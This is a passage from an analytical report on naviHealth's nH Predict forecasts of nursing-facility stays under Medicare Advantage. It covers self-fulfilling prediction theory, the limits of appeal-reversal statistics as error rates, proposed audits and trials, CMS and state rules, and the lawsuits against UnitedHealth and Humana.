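### What nobody has measured

We still lack a study that compares patients before and after an insurer began to manage stays against a forecast. Roy and colleagues' data end in 2021, so they can't show the effect of the 3 and 1 percent goals documented for naviHealth's coordinators in 2022 and 2023. Data from those years would also need to identify which insurers used naviHealth, because an average across all private plans would include patients whose stays naviHealth didn't manage.

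CVS's program might be easier to study because it started in two states and then spread to others. Researchers could check whether stays got shorter when the program reached each state, whether more patients then returned to hospital or died, and whether these changes reversed after the program ended in 2023. They could study UnitedHealthcare's 2021 transfer of reviews to naviHealth in a similar way, although the pandemic and the company's other changes would complicate the comparison.

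To separate the forecast's effect from that of naviHealth's other work, researchers would also need each patient's predicted length of stay and the date coverage ended. They could then compare patients in similar health whose coverage ended near the forecast date with those whose plans kept paying after it, and follow both groups after they went home.

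## Can forecast accuracy or appeal results show that the cut-offs were right?

An insurer can count how many stays ended close to the forecast, but staff who work toward a forecast make it look accurate. Patients' lawyers can point to how many denials failed on appeal, though the few patients who appeal may be quite unlike those who don't. Both numbers are easier to collect than data on patients' health after discharge.

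### When staff work toward the forecast

At the Northeast health plan in naviHealth's 2019 white paper, the average stay fell from well above the company's target to slightly below it. Judged as a forecast, the target became far more accurate over those years because patients were going home sooner, while the target itself hardly changed.

An insurer has a good deal of control over when coverage ends, so a close match between the forecast and the actual end date may come from enforcing the forecast rather than from the forecast's quality. Accuracy is better evidence of skill in a weather forecaster, who can't affect the weather.

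A poor match between forecast and actual stays would be more informative than a close one. If stays kept running well past the forecast even though coordinators had a target to prevent that, the forecasts were probably too short.

### A model can look better while patients do worse

Medical researchers have worked out when this can happen with models that guide treatment. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, use a deliberately simple setting. One feature, X, divides patients into two groups. Doctors either give a treatment or withhold it, and an outcome such as survival either happens or doesn't. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one. The model, f, then estimates each group's chance of the outcome, and doctors treat a patient only if

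f(X) > λ

where λ is a threshold they have chosen.

The researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who had the outcome got a higher estimate than a random patient who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if at least one group has worse outcomes than under the old policy. A model that meets both conditions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

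The paper's main example is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer, because of the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months. The model's estimates of six-month survival are also 60 and 40 percent. If the hospital then stops treating patients whose estimate is below 50 percent, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumors survive that long. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the groups' survival rates has widened. Twenty more people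 have died, but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better.

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a treatment never makes the outcome less likely, giving it only to patients with a good predicted outcome can't lower the AUC. This is true however well or badly the model ranked patients beforehand, so a good result in earlier testing offers no protection. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even when the treatment helped patients on average.

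The AUC can rise or fall when care improves. If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same rule would give some patients a helpful treatment for the first time, and the AUC would still rise. But if doctors give heart drugs to the people a model rates as high-risk, fewer of them have heart attacks. Their outcomes become more like those of low-risk people, so the AUC falls, and a hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

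### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated when its forecasts match the average outcomes among cases given the same forecast. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal the problem, because the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumors a 40 percent chance of survival when only 20 percent survive.

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a more general result. A model that matches average outcomes before doctors use it will still match them afterwards only if, for each group, doctors' treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. The reasoning is short. If the estimate equals the old average and also equals the new one, the two averages must be equal. A model that passes both checks has therefore changed nothing that matters, so it was no use for deciding treatment.

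This makes it hard for UnitedHealth to claim both accurate forecasts and savings. Optum executives wrote that naviHealth shortened nursing-facility stays by 15 to 25 percent. If an average stay would have been 20 days and naviHealth cut it to 16, a 20-day forecast would now be too long, and a 16-day forecast would match only the shortened stays. If the savings are real, a close match between forecasts and current stays shows only that the forecasts describe stays that naviHealth manages.

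The theorems assume that the mix of patients stays the same, that the old policy treats everyone alike, and that the developer uses the model once without retraining it. These are strong assumptions. Nursing-facility coverage fits none of them neatly, and its outcome is a number of days.

The calibration result is also weaker for real patients. With only two groups, each estimate applies to one kind of patient, but thousands of different people may share a 17-day forecast. A plan could cut some of their stays while facilities lengthened others, and the average would still be 17. Calibration before and after would show only that the average stay hadn't changed, and many patients could still have lost care.

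### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast can exist. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows how to find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump, as long as the outcomes have upper and lower limits. The method learns from the outcomes that each forecast produces, and its remaining error roughly halves each time the number of cases quadruples.

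The forecasts can also meet a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires them to match average outcomes within particular groups, such as women over 85 or people recovering from a stroke. Someone who saw only the data might think the forecasts were very accurate and had no influence on events.

Yet such forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose a program forecasts each patient's chance of going home within 20 days, and coordinators act on it. If the forecast is 100 percent, they prepare early and the patient always leaves in time. If it is 0 percent, nobody prepares and the patient always stays longer. If it is 50 percent, coordinators have no guidance, and half the patients leave in time for reasons nobody could predict from their records.

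A program that gives everyone 50 percent is then perfectly calibrated in every group. But it gives every patient the same forecast, so it explains none of the variation in when they leave. A program that gives everyone 100 percent, or everyone 0 percent, would also be calibrated and would never be wrong. Calibration can't show which of these programs is best for patients, because that depends on who was ready to go home. Perdomo proved that a perfectly calibrated model can even have the largest error of all the models compared, when each is judged on the outcomes it produces.

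naviHealth's variance target is an even weaker check than calibration, because it uses only total days. In the earlier example of ten patients who needed between 7 and 48 days of care, a forecast of 18 days for each would give a variance of exactly zero if all ten stayed as long as they needed. The forecast would still say nothing about who needed 7 days and who needed 48.

### Where the 90 percent error rate comes from

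The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that opened the Minnesota lawsuit makes the well-known allegation that UnitedHealth knew its model had "a 90% error rate". The allegation is based on a later paragraph, which states "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reverse more than 90 percent of denials. Lawyers use that phrase for something their clients believe but can't yet prove, and the paragraph cites no data.

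Even if the reversal figure is right, it isn't an error rate for nH Predict. The program forecasts a number of days, so its error would be the gap between that number and some measure of the days a patient stayed or needed. A reversal shows that someone overruled a plan's decision to end coverage, and that decision could be right or wrong whether the forecast was reasonable or far off.

The complaint also puts the share of denied members who appeal at roughly 0.2 percent. That figure comes from a study by KFF, a health policy research organization, of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65. The study wasn't about Medicare. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both figures and adds that patients win more than 80 percent of appeals against refused prior authorization. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported the 90 percent figure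 as an allegation but gave the 0.2 percent figure without mentioning that it came from a different kind of insurance.

The 90 percent figure has to refer to the denials that patients appealed, not to all denials. If only 0.2 percent of patients appeal, appeals can't reverse more than 0.2 percent of denials.

Suppose a plan issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. If a successful appeal proves the denial wrong and a failed one proves it right, we know about those 200 and nothing about the other 99,800. If all the others were right, 180 denials were wrong, or 0.18 percent. If all the others were wrong, the total is 99,980, or 99.98 percent. In general, if a is the share of denials that patients appeal and r is the share of appeals they win, the share of wrong denials lies between

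a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

Common sense narrows this range a little, but the direction isn't clear. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than if every denial were appealed. But someone with dementia and no family nearby may have a strong case and never appeal.

### What the official appeal figures cover

Better figures now exist for Medicare Advantage, mostly on prior authorization. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers every type of service. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, more than fifty times the rate in the lawsuit. Of these appeals, 80.7 percent succeeded at least in part.

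The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that 19 insurers refused 12 percent of requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 percent of those it handled. When patients appealed its refusals, insurers reversed 97 percent.

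The 97 percent figure is higher than the one in the lawsuit, but it concerns requests for admission to a facility that naviHealth denied. UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests a year earlier. The figure is therefore poor evidence about the forecast, although it reflects badly on naviHealth's reviews.

The inspector general's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found much lower reversal rates for the more expensive hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the corresponding shares of patients who appealed. The table applies the formula above to each set of figures.

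| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the Minnesota complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation-hospital admission, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
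| Long-term acute care hospital admission, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Even the lower limits hold only if a successful appeal means the denial was wrong, and insurers dispute that. The lobbying group AHIP told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from faulty paperwork. If a hospital leaves out the therapist's notes and supplies them on appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the first request and to approve the second. The inspector general also said its data can't show whether a denial was inappropriate.

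KFF suggests that insurers might also reverse refusals on appeal to protect their plans' quality ratings, which fall if an independent reviewer overturns a refusal the insurer has upheld. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to concede them. The ratings incentive applies to all three kinds of facility, so it can't by itself explain why reversals are so much more common for nursing facilities. Cost may be part of the reason, since an average stay in 2023 cost Traditional Medicare $16,000 in a nursing facility and $43,000 in a long-term acute care hospital.

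UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing-facility refusals that patients appealed, according to Healthcare Dive. Either almost all of those refusals were wrong, or the company grants almost any appeal whether or not the refusal was correct. Both explanations are troubling because more than four in five patients across the 19 insurers never appealed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which has the newest national data, puts the 2025 reversal rate at 67 percent for six large Medicare Advantage insurers. The fall from 80.7 percent may not be a real improvement, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests and weights insurers by their membership. The calculation in the table can't be done for 2025 because insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

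### Appeals against ending a stay

Decisions to end an approved stay are more closely connected to the forecast. Outside contractors decide the first appeal, so the insurer can't inflate the reversal rate by conceding early. The American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) reports that Acentra Health ruled for private-plan members in 48 percent of their appeals against the end of nursing-facility coverage.

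This figure is the closest public check on the lawsuit's 90 percent, and it is much lower. Patients who lose can appeal again, so the final share of reversals would be somewhat higher. However, Acentra separately reviewed private plans' decisions and judged that 92 percent of patients still needed skilled care. The two results probably cover different cases or measure different things, since a patient can need some skilled care without needing it every day in a facility.

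Repeated denials also make the share overturned on appeal harder to interpret. Gary Bent won two appeals and lost the third, so two-thirds of his denials were overturned, yet his coverage still ended. The number of appeals is also weak evidence about the cut-offs. Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* reports a 198 percent increase in appeals since August 2019, while Medicare enrollment grew by 10 percent. Plans may have ended more stays too early, but private plans also gained members, and more patients may have learned they could appeal.

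No national figure appears to exist for the share of these notices that patients appeal. If patients appealed 10 percent of them and reviewers reversed 48 percent of those, the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong.

### An audit that included denials nobody appealed

The HHS Office of Inspector General avoided this problem in an earlier audit, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by choosing denials at random, whether or not anyone had appealed. It sampled 247 of the 12,273 eligible prior authorization denials issued in the first week of June 2019 by 15 of the largest insurers, which together had nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members.

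Coding experts checked each file against Medicare's rules, and physicians reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. The auditors counted a service as medically necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed. In one case, the panel thought an insurer had wrongly refused a patient a nursing facility. The insurer had said that care at home would be enough, but the patient had bedsores and a skin infection, could stand for only a few minutes, and could no longer use a walker.

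The audit estimated that 13.3 percent of denials met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 percent. KFF reported that patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials in the same year and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. Anyone who assumed that appealed denials were typical of all denials would have overestimated the share of wrong denials about sixfold.

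But the audit also shows that appeals corrected few of the wrong denials. Insurers had reversed only 2.8 percent of denials as wrong within three months, so nearly four in five of the wrong ones still stood. In the sample, every wrong denial that a patient had appealed was reversed, but most patients didn't appeal.

The 13 percent isn't an error rate for nH Predict either. It covers scans, injections and walkers as well as nursing facilities, but not decisions to end a stay, and the sample was too small to give a rate for each service. The sampled week came about a month before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare. The auditors also depended on the records that insurers sent them. The audit is useful here mainly for its method.

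### Tests that would work

An auditor could apply the same method to shortened stays by drawing a random sample of coverage endings, including those patients accepted. Physicians would read each chart up to a chosen morning and decide whether the patient met Medicare's test that day. They shouldn't see the forecast, the plan's decision or anything that happened later. Some charts should come from days when the plan kept paying, so that reviewers couldn't assume every patient had lost coverage. Reviewing those charts would also show how often plans pay for care that patients no longer need.

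Two physicians should read each chart independently, so that the auditor can see how much of the apparent error is a difference of opinion. If about 13 percent of endings were wrong, a simple random sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. The auditor could also compare endings on the forecast date with endings on other days. If those on the forecast date were wrong more often, the date was probably influencing decisions that should have depended on the patient's condition.

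A blind review can find mistakes but can't show what caused them. For that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, get access to a model. naviHealth could do this with its coordinators. The software would still produce and store a forecast for every patient, but half the coordinators wouldn't see it, and neither would their supervisors or the medical directors on those cases. naviHealth would also have to suspend the variance target for that half, or those coordinators would still have a reason to work out the forecast.

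Suppose coordinators can see the forecasts for only half of the patients, and the forecasts average 17 days in both halves. Patients whose forecasts are hidden stay 20 days on average, and the others stay 17.5. The forecasts are therefore three days too short on average when nobody manages stays to match them, and showing them to coordinators shortens stays by 2.5 days. If coordinators could see every forecast, the average forecast would appear to be only half a day too short.

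Researchers would still need to find out whether those 2.5 days were waste. They could compare deaths, falls, returns to hospital, patients' ability to look after themselves, and what families paid. They should count from the day the patient entered the facility. If they counted 30 days from discharge, the period would start earlier for patients discharged earlier, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

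A company of this size could run such a trial. If 14 percent of patients normally return to hospital, researchers would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 16 percent. Assigning whole caseloads at random would increase that number, perhaps several times over. But UnitedHealthcare approved about 238,000 nursing-facility admissions in 2022, so even 50,000 patients would be about a fifth of one year's total.

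If naviHealth refused to run a trial, researchers with access to nH Predict could still test it on Traditional Medicare patients in the facilities that treat naviHealth's patients. Nobody manages the Traditional Medicare patients' stays to fit the forecasts. The researchers could run the software on these patients' records without telling the staff, then compare its errors with those for naviHealth's patients. If the forecasts missed by an average of nine days for Traditional Medicare patients and four for naviHealth's, a likely reason would be that naviHealth managed stays to fit the forecasts. Differences in the two groups' health and in what they pay for each day could also explain the gap, so the researchers would have to match patients carefully.

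## Which remedy fits: physician review, limits on targets, disclosure or a different model?

Regulators, lawmakers and judges have acted without waiting for such tests. Most of their measures concern the final step, when a physician decides whether the plan should stop paying. But a forecast can influence a stay much earlier, and a rule about physicians' decisions can leave unchanged the data that trained the model, the goals naviHealth set for its coordinators, the date of the review and the choice of cases to send to a physician.

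### What the Medicare rule requires

In April 2023, CMS issued the main federal rule on how private plans decide coverage. The rule applied to coverage from January 1, 2024, and CMS explained it in an FAQ in February 2024, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Utilization Management and Use of AI* (2024). Plans must apply Traditional Medicare's coverage test to each patient's circumstances. Before a plan denies care on medical grounds, a physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case.

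*CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, quotes CMS guidance that an algorithm breaks the rules if it bases coverage on "a larger data set" and ignores the patient's own history, the doctor's advice and the notes in the chart. The National Law Review describes a CMS example that closely fits nH Predict, in which a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone. CMS added that the plan must reassess the patient before issuing a termination notice, and may end coverage only if the patient no longer meets the coverage criteria at that point.

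The requirement to reassess the patient matters more than the ban on using the prediction "alone". The medical director in Frances Walter's case cited her 16.6-day forecast but also said she had recovered enough, so a plan could argue that the forecast was only one of two reasons. A duty to examine her present condition would be harder to avoid, because a forecast made on admission contains no information about how she is now.

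Physician review also protects patients only if the physician has time to read the chart. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that Cigna's doctors themselves denied claims in batches, at about one a second, using a different program.

Careful reading by a physician costs little compared with the care at stake, though insurers are right that it costs money. If a physician spends half an hour on each case and costs the plan $200 an hour, each review costs $100. Judith Sullivan's extra days in her facility cost about $578 each. Ending every one of the roughly 238,000 nursing-facility admissions that UnitedHealthcare approved in 2022 with such a review would take about 60 full-time physicians.

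### Does the rule reach a staff target?

Physician review probably doesn't directly address the effect of a target. Suppose a coordinator who is over the variance limit moves a patient's review from day 20 to day 16. A medical director who has never seen the forecast reads the chart, decides that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care, and records clinical reasons. The plan has reassessed the patient as CMS requires, but if the director is mistaken, the patient has lost coverage on day 16 because of the target.

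Medicare bars plans from paying physicians to limit a particular patient's necessary care, but naviHealth's coordinators are mostly nurses and therapists, and their target covered a whole caseload. A regulator could still argue that a plan isn't judging patients individually if its staff have a reason to treat them all like the average. That argument would be much stronger with evidence that the target changed what coordinators sent to physicians, such as charts that left out a recent infection.

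The American Hospital Association told CMS in October 2023 that some plans had signaled they would carry on as before despite the new rule (Wisconsin Hospital Association, 2024). CMS planned 2024 audits of insurers that together covered about 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members. An auditor who reads denied cases can spot a missing reassessment but is unlikely to find a staff target, because the target would be in personnel records. To find it, the auditor would have to ask for coordinators' goals and compare review dates with forecasts.

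Acentra Health found that 92 percent of the patients in its review still needed skilled care when the notice came, which suggests that the rule hasn't ended early cut-offs. CMS has since strengthened appeals. Since 2025, patients can get a fast appeal even if they miss the deadline or have already left the facility, which helps people who go home because they fear the bill. In an April 2025 rule, CMS also confirmed that patients can appeal decisions that plans make during a course of care, but it left out the separate safeguards on artificial intelligence that it had proposed. These changes help patients correct a wrong decision afterwards but don't change why the review happened on a particular day.

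### The Senate subcommittee's recommendations

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made three recommendations to CMS in October 2024:

- collect prior authorization data separately for each type of service
- audit insurers whose denial rates rise sharply
- expand the rules for plans' utilization management committees so that predictive tools don't have undue influence on human reviewers

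The first two would have drawn attention to UnitedHealthcare early, since its refusal rate for nursing-facility admissions nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020. But both rely on prior authorization data, so they could miss an insurer that approves almost everyone and then ends their stays too soon. The figures that insurers began publishing in 2026 have a similar gap and combine all types of service.

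The recommendation on undue influence comes closest to addressing the problem at naviHealth. It would cover a physician who makes the decision personally but gives the forecast too much weight. The ban on using a prediction "alone" may not cover that case. The April 2023 rule already requires each plan that reviews care to have a committee, led by a medical director, check its review policies every year. The committee could examine staff goals and review schedules along with the software.

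It is hard to decide how much influence is undue. The committee could measure the influence by giving physicians identical charts with different forecasts. If they ended coverage for 40 of 100 patients when the forecast was 12 days and for 25 when it was 24 days, the forecast alone would have changed 15 decisions. Any clear difference is hard to defend when the decision should depend on the patient's condition. The committee would also need to test coordinators, who see the forecast as part of their job and decide which cases go to a physician.

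### State laws and the federal override

California went further than CMS in some respects with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on January 1, 2025. When an insurer uses artificial intelligence to review care, the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers must also let state regulators inspect the tool and must review its performance periodically.

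Since September 2025, Texas has barred reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", which is stricter than CMS's wording. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

These laws probably give Medicare Advantage members little protection. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that federal standards for these plans override "any State law or regulation" except those on licensing and solvency. Until 2003, the federal standards overrode only state laws that were inconsistent with them. Congress removed that condition, so even a state law that agrees with Medicare's rules may be unenforceable against a plan.

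In the Humana lawsuit, the plaintiffs argued that Humana broke North Carolina's law on unfair competition by delegating the evaluation of claims to nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed this state-law claim because Medicare already regulates how plans make these decisions (*Memorandum Opinion Order*, 2025). The ruling did not concern California's law, but the same reasoning would probably apply. A Californian with insurance through an employer may therefore have a protection that her mother, in a Medicare Advantage plan, can't enforce. An insurer that uses the same review process for both kinds of plan might follow the stricter rule for both, but it wouldn't have to.

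### What the lawsuits could change

The Minnesota plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five because federal law overrode them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith survived. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could compare the company's conduct with that promise without interpreting Medicare's coverage rules.

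The judge also had to decide whether the patients could sue, since none had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal. He excused them because of two allegations, which he had to accept as true at that stage. The plaintiffs said that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that came near the end of the process. If so, hardly anyone could get the final decision that normally comes before a lawsuit. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, stresses that this exception rested on the facts of this case, so patients in other cases may still have to finish their appeals.

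In August 2025, the Kentucky judge relied heavily on that decision but let four claims against Humana proceed. Humana had argued that its plan document was not a contract, although the document includes the words "part of our contract with you". Humana also argued that CMS already polices misleading plan documents. The judge answered that, on the plaintiffs' account, no patient would finish the appeals, so CMS would never review Humana's conduct.

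Besides the two contract claims, the judge allowed a claim that Humana concealed its use of artificial intelligence and a claim for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money it had no right to. Judge Tunheim had dismissed an unjust enrichment claim because he saw it as a dispute about which medical payments Medicare required. The Kentucky judge saw the one against Humana as a complaint that members had paid for a service they didn't receive. One passage in her opinion lists this claim among the barred ones, but her final order lets it go ahead.

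UnitedHealth then asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to consider first whether naviHealth had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the eight named plaintiffs, and to allow evidence about other patients only if those plaintiffs' claims survived. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 because the two kinds of evidence overlapped too much and splitting them could force the plaintiffs to litigate the same issues twice. The decision also matters for the dispute over the forecast, because evidence from thousands of stays might show whether coverage tended to end on forecast dates, and eight stays are too few to show this.

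In March 2026, Elkins, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and how naviHealth evaluated coordinators. The order also covers how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw the software, what savings on post-acute care the company expected from buying naviHealth, and what government investigators had asked about. The source code would add little about the staff target, which the personnel records should reveal. The refusal to order the underlying data is a greater loss, because without them outsiders can't tell whether the program was trained on stays that naviHealth had already shortened.

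The latest dispute is over the plaintiffs' attempt to recover a "price premium", the extra amount members paid for insurance that lacked the promised review. This approach could let them estimate losses without working out how many days each patient should have had. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) explains that they asked for UnitedHealth's bids to Medicare from 2017 onward to calculate this amount. One weakness is that many Medicare Advantage members pay their plan no monthly premium.

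UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages that depend on second-guessing a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defense too late. They also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine didn't apply because a company had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense on September 1, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026), but the defense may still fail.

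On their current schedules, neither the Minnesota court nor the Kentucky court is likely to rule on class-action status before April 2027. The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for that status and set December 6, 2027 as the trial-ready date. In September, Elkins moved one expert deadline back a month and asked the parties to propose new dates for the rest. The Kentucky court gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026 to ask for class-action status and Humana until January 13, 2027 to respond.

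The plaintiffs in both cases want the court to award damages and stop the practice. Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v Humana Inc* lists both aims for the Humana suit. But a contract claim enforces only what the insurer promised. If UnitedHealthcare lost, it could, with CMS's approval, reword future plan documents to say that software helps decide when to review a stay. Members would know more about the process, but coordinators could still have a target.

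### Staff goals without the forecast

An insurer could stop judging staff by how closely stays match the forecast. Coordinators could still use the forecast to order a ramp or arrange home care, but they would no longer gain anything by moving a review forward. This is probably the most cost-effective remedy, because it needs no new software or extra physicians.

Insurers would lose an easy way to spot coordinators who neglect discharge planning. They could instead count the days that patients remain in a facility after being ready to leave. Days spent waiting for a ramp that the coordinator ordered too late would count as avoidable delay, but another week of care for pneumonia would not. Someone other than the coordinator should record when the patient is ready, because a coordinator with a poor score could hide a delay by recording a later date.

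naviHealth's defense that the 1 percent figure was a company-wide one suggests a compromise. The company could monitor total days across all its patients, where chance matters little, and keep the figure out of individual and team goals. Executives could still pass the pressure down informally. But a supervisor without individual figures would find it harder to ask one coordinator to explain a single slow recovery.

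The target could also be kept but changed to count shortfalls as well as overruns. A coordinator whose patients stayed 80 days against a forecast of 100 would then miss the target. This would discourage early discharges, but it would do so by rewarding coordinators for matching the forecast. A coordinator whose patients were leaving early could improve the figure by keeping someone who was ready to go home.

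### Review dates set by clinical events

Plans could schedule a review when a patient reaches a milestone in recovery, such as finishing a course of intravenous antibiotics or climbing stairs for the first time. Dolores Millam's doctor had told her to keep weight off her leg for six weeks. A review at the end of that period would have come in mid-September, but she received her notice in August.

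The table compares ways of timing reviews for the invented group of ten patients who need between 7 and 48 days of care. It assumes that facilities keep every patient until coverage ends. The third column gives the average loss if physicians wrongly end coverage in 5 percent of reviews of patients who still qualify and no one appeals. The other columns assume that physicians make no mistakes.

| When coverage can end | Reviews | Needed days lost | Unneeded days possible |
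|---|---|---|---|
| On day 18 for everyone, without a review | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| At a review on day 18, then weekly | 18 | 5 | 56 |
| At weekly reviews from day 7 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| At reviews every three days | 63 | 30 | 9 |
| At a review when the facility reports that the patient is ready, two days late | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Using the forecast as a ceiling deprives patients of the most care and still allows 46 unneeded days. Starting reviews on the forecast date does patients much less harm, as long as physicians ignore the forecast and coordinators don't bring reviews forward. Very frequent reviews remove most of the unneeded days, but patients then lose 30 needed days to mistakes.

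Reviews based on clinical events do best in the table, but only because the facility reports promptly. A facility that is paid by the day has a reason to report late. If it waited a week each time, the ten patients could stay 70 unneeded days. This risk is the insurers' most serious objection to giving up control of the schedule. A plan could address it with a weekly check by a coordinator, who would refer the case for review only if the chart showed that the patient's condition had changed. The plan could also pay facilities a fixed sum per stay, but they would then gain by sending patients home early.

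Delay is also expensive. With weekly reviews, the ten patients could stay an average of three unneeded days each, which would cost about $1,700 per patient at the price Sullivan paid. Across 238,000 admissions, that would come to more than $400 million a year. The actual cost would be lower, since many patients leave as soon as they can and plans negotiate their own rates. But an insurer that paid this cost would earn less or offer members fewer extra benefits.

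### Ranges in place of single dates

A range would make it harder to treat one day as the correct one. But nH Predict predicted a range of 14.2 to 17.8 days for Jim, the 81-year-old with pneumonia and Covid, and the denial still came on day 16. That range was too narrow to be of much use for one patient. If the lengths of similar stays followed a bell curve around the range's midpoint, with a standard deviation of 8 days, fewer than one in five would fall inside the range.

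A forecast centered on 17 days would have to run from about 7 days to 27 to include 80 percent of such stays. A family would still know from that range to start looking for a carer in the first week and not to count on having a parent home within three weeks. A range that wide is a poor management target for an insurer, which is part of the reason to use one.

A range makes planning less precise, and someone might book home care too early. Staff could also treat the upper end as a new deadline, or facilities could keep patients until then. Staff goals therefore need to change too, because a supervisor could still calculate the midpoint and enforce it.

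### Changing the model

An ordinary model estimates how long similar patients stayed under whatever rules applied to them. A more informative one would state those rules. For a patient with details x, the two forecasts are:

ordinary forecast = average stay of past patients with details x

policy forecast = average stay of patients with details x if the plan followed policy a

Here a policy might be "continue coverage until the facility's staff judge the patient ready" or "manage stays as the most efficient facilities do". The difference matters for a benchmark like the one in naviHealth's 2019 white paper, which was about four days shorter than stays under ordinary care at the Northeast health plan. A coordinator who saw only the shorter forecast might take it for a neutral prediction, but one who saw forecasts for both policies would know that the shorter one was partly a goal.

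The policy forecast is harder to produce because the developer needs records from patients treated under that policy or good grounds for estimating what would have happened to them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that a company's own records may not be enough. An insurer that managed every stay the same way would have to get outside data or vary its practice for some patients.

Training the model on stays that nobody tried to match to a forecast would prevent the downward drift that prediction theory describes. Traditional Medicare is the obvious source, since facilities there decide when most patients leave. But its records reflect the daily charge that starts on day 21 and the facilities' interest in longer stays, so using them would replace one set of financial pressures with another. Insurers could also reasonably object that unnecessary days in those past stays would make every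 new forecast too long.

A cheaper alternative is to keep the existing records but mark the stays that a plan cut short. Statisticians have methods for handling such records, which they call censored because each gives only the minimum time the patient would otherwise have stayed.

Suppose three equally large groups need 10, 20 and 30 days, the forecast is 20 days, and the plan cuts short half of the stays that would exceed it. The average recorded stay falls to 18.3 days. One method of correcting for the cuts starts by counting 10 days for everyone. It adds 10 more for the two-thirds who were still there after day 10, and another 10 for the one-third who still needed care after day 20. It estimates those last days from the patients whose stays the plan did not cut. The total averages 20 days per patient, which is the true average need.

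This works only if the patients who stayed on were similar to those whose coverage ended. If only the sickest win their appeals, the estimate will be too high. If the plan cuts off everyone on day 20, there will be no records of later days to learn from. naviHealth must also record why each stay ended, and it has not said whether it does.

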